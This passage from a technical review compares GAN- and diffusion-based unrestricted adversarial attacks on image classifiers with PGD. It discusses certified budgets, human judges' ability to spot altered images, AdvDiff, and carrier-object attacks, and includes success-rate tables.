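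A certificate also covers only perturbations up to a set size. Song and colleagues attacked two certified networks whose certificates guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of pictures. Their GAN search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. Both sets of figures can be true because the search was not held to the 0.1 limit, and Song and colleagues say their result does not mean that the defence is broken.

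They also ran 100-step PGD on the same networks with a larger budget. PGD succeeded on 86.0% of pictures on the first network with a limit of 0.31, and on 83.5% on the second with a limit of 0.2. This pixel-based gradient search came within about five points of the GAN on both networks once it could also leave the certified ball. Most of the difference between a rate of at most 5.8% and one of 88.8% comes from the limit, so that difference can't count as evidence that generators match or beat gradient search at the same budget.

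Adding generated pictures to a classifier's training data may not be enough to defend it. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly retrained their GAN against a classifier, added 80,000 of its pictures to the training set and trained the classifier further. After 30 rounds, a newly retrained GAN could still generate pictures that fooled the classifier. The same kind of training did stop Song and colleagues' attack, which uses a fixed GAN.

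### Whether real attackers keep to a budget

A real attacker does not have to keep perturbations within 8/255. Song and colleagues give the example of someone who replaces a stop sign with one made to fool a car's classifier, rather than putting stickers on the old sign. The new sign can have a different size or font as long as drivers recognise it. Dunn and colleagues go further, saying that small-perturbation attacks "are not a realistic security concern". In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) fooled a commercial face-matching service with newly generated faces rather than slightly altered photographs.

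On this view, the unrestricted success rates matter more than the gap at a fixed ε. This is a fair point for a defender whose system accepts any picture, because a network that resists PGD at ε = 0.3 but misclassifies most of a GAN's digits is not safe to rely on. The argument is weaker when the attacker needs to get a particular picture past a content filter, for example, because a GAN that generates other pictures doesn't help with that one.

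An attacker who can ignore the pixel budget can also run gradient search without it. Modeling attackers realistically is therefore a reason to relax the limit for both kinds of attack, not only for the generator.

### Using the same limit for both attacks

A fair comparison could use human judgment to limit how far each attack may change an image. At least two standards are possible: people must still recognize the original class, or they must also be unable to tell that the image is artificial. PGD at 0.31 might do well by the first standard and badly by the second, because a digit can be readable and still look obviously altered.

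Song and colleagues tested the second standard. They paired each adversarial picture with a real one and asked workers to pick out the artificial one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Certified network | PGD: success | PGD: workers spotted it | GAN search: success | GAN search: workers spotted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86.0% | 92.9% | 86.6% | 76.8% |
| Second | 83.5% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 78.2% |

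At similar success rates, the GAN's pictures were harder to spot than PGD's, although workers still found more than three quarters of them. To be equally hard to spot, PGD would probably need a smaller budget and succeed less often. This is good evidence for searching a GAN's input instead of the pixels when pictures have to look natural. We can learn little from it about trained generators, because the GAN attack was itself a gradient search.

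PGD also made no attempt to look natural. A stronger baseline would solve

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le \tau$$

where d measures how different two pictures look and τ is the largest difference allowed. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, cite a 2020 attack by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises distance between a network's features instead of between pixels. *AT-GAN* did not include this kind of attack among its baselines.

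An experimenter could test a trained generator by starting from 1,000 generated pictures whose labels people have confirmed. A perceptual gradient search, a search over z and a retrained generator would each get the same number of attempts to make an adversarial version of each picture. Judges who don't know which attack made which picture would then label the results. An attack would succeed on a picture if the classifier misclassifies the result and the judges still give it the original label. The success rate would count failed searches in its denominator.

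### Diffusion models

Recent unrestricted attacks mostly use diffusion models instead of GANs. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, argue that GANs are a poor fit for this purpose. A GAN's input has relatively few numbers, so pushing it towards a wrong label can change what the picture shows or distort it, and the success rate hides such cases. Their attack spreads the push over the denoising steps. After each ordinary step has produced x_{t−1}, it adds

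$$\sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_t \mid x_{t-1})$$

where p_f is the target's probability for the wrong label y_t, σ_t is the noise level and s is the strength of the push. The attack can repeat the whole process, using the gradient at the finished picture to improve the starting noise. With 50 denoising steps and two passes, that takes 102 classifier gradients for one picture.

Such an attack is a gradient search guided by a generative model, so its success rate is not evidence about single-pass generators. Dai and colleagues also say that their attack cannot be clearly compared with PGD or AutoAttack at 8/255, because their images have no original from which to measure a perturbation.

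The number of attempts can change which diffusion attack looks best. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a diffusion model on pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, and let the attack choose the pose and background. When the attack kept the best of ten samples, it made ResNet-50 return the chosen wrong label for 97.8% of 780 combinations of subject and target, compared with 84.2% for the best earlier attack. With only one sample, its success rate was 81.4%.

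Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, published in September 2026, try to keep such attacks from spoiling the main subject. They add a second object to the background, called a carrier, to absorb part of the change. The attack rescales the whole gradient to a fixed size, so the subject's share of the change is

$$\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2+\|g_C\|^2+\|g_R\|^2}}$$

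where g_S, g_C and g_R are the parts of the gradient that fall on the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture. If g_S has length 3 and g_R has length 4, the subject's share is 0.60 without a carrier. A carrier gradient of length 12 cuts it to 0.23.

They tested three versions on 600 combinations of subject and target label. CRA pastes the subject onto a new background, and CIRA repaints the background around it. Both then partly undo the finished picture and regenerate it, using ResNet-50's gradient in the last 15 of 50 steps. JIA repaints the background and attacks at the same time. The carrier was either an example of the target label, such as a real school bus in the background when the label was "school bus", or a different object.

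| Attack | Carrier | ResNet-50, full access | Other networks, target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | – | 93.3% | 2.2% |
| NatADiff (earlier attack) | – | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| CRA | Different object | 96.5% | 7.2% |
| CRA | Target object | 98.0% | 34.2% |
| CIRA | Different object | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| CIRA | Target object | 99.7% | 52.1% |
| JIA | Different object | 29.7% | 5.1% |
| JIA | Target object | 74.2% | 55.1% |

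With full access to the target model, CRA and CIRA succeeded 95.0 to 99.7% of the time, but JIA did much worse. NatADiff's 31.8% success rate depends on its settings. Stronger guidance from the classifier raised it to 98.8%, but damaged the image's subject so much that a detection program found the subject both before and after the attack in only 51% of cases.

Transfer rates were far lower, even though a transfer attack counted as successful if the target label was anywhere in the other network's top five. The highest transfer rates are the least convincing, because listing "school bus" for a picture that contains a school bus is not a mistake. Before any attack, ResNet-50 had the target label in its top five for 278 of the 600 CIRA pictures with a target object. With a different object as the carrier, no version had a transfer rate above 7.2%.

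The human check in this study doesn't show whether the target label was wrong. For each of 5,400 pictures, three people chose the main subject from four labels, and the majority picked the intended subject for all but two pictures. They were not asked whether the target object was also in the picture.
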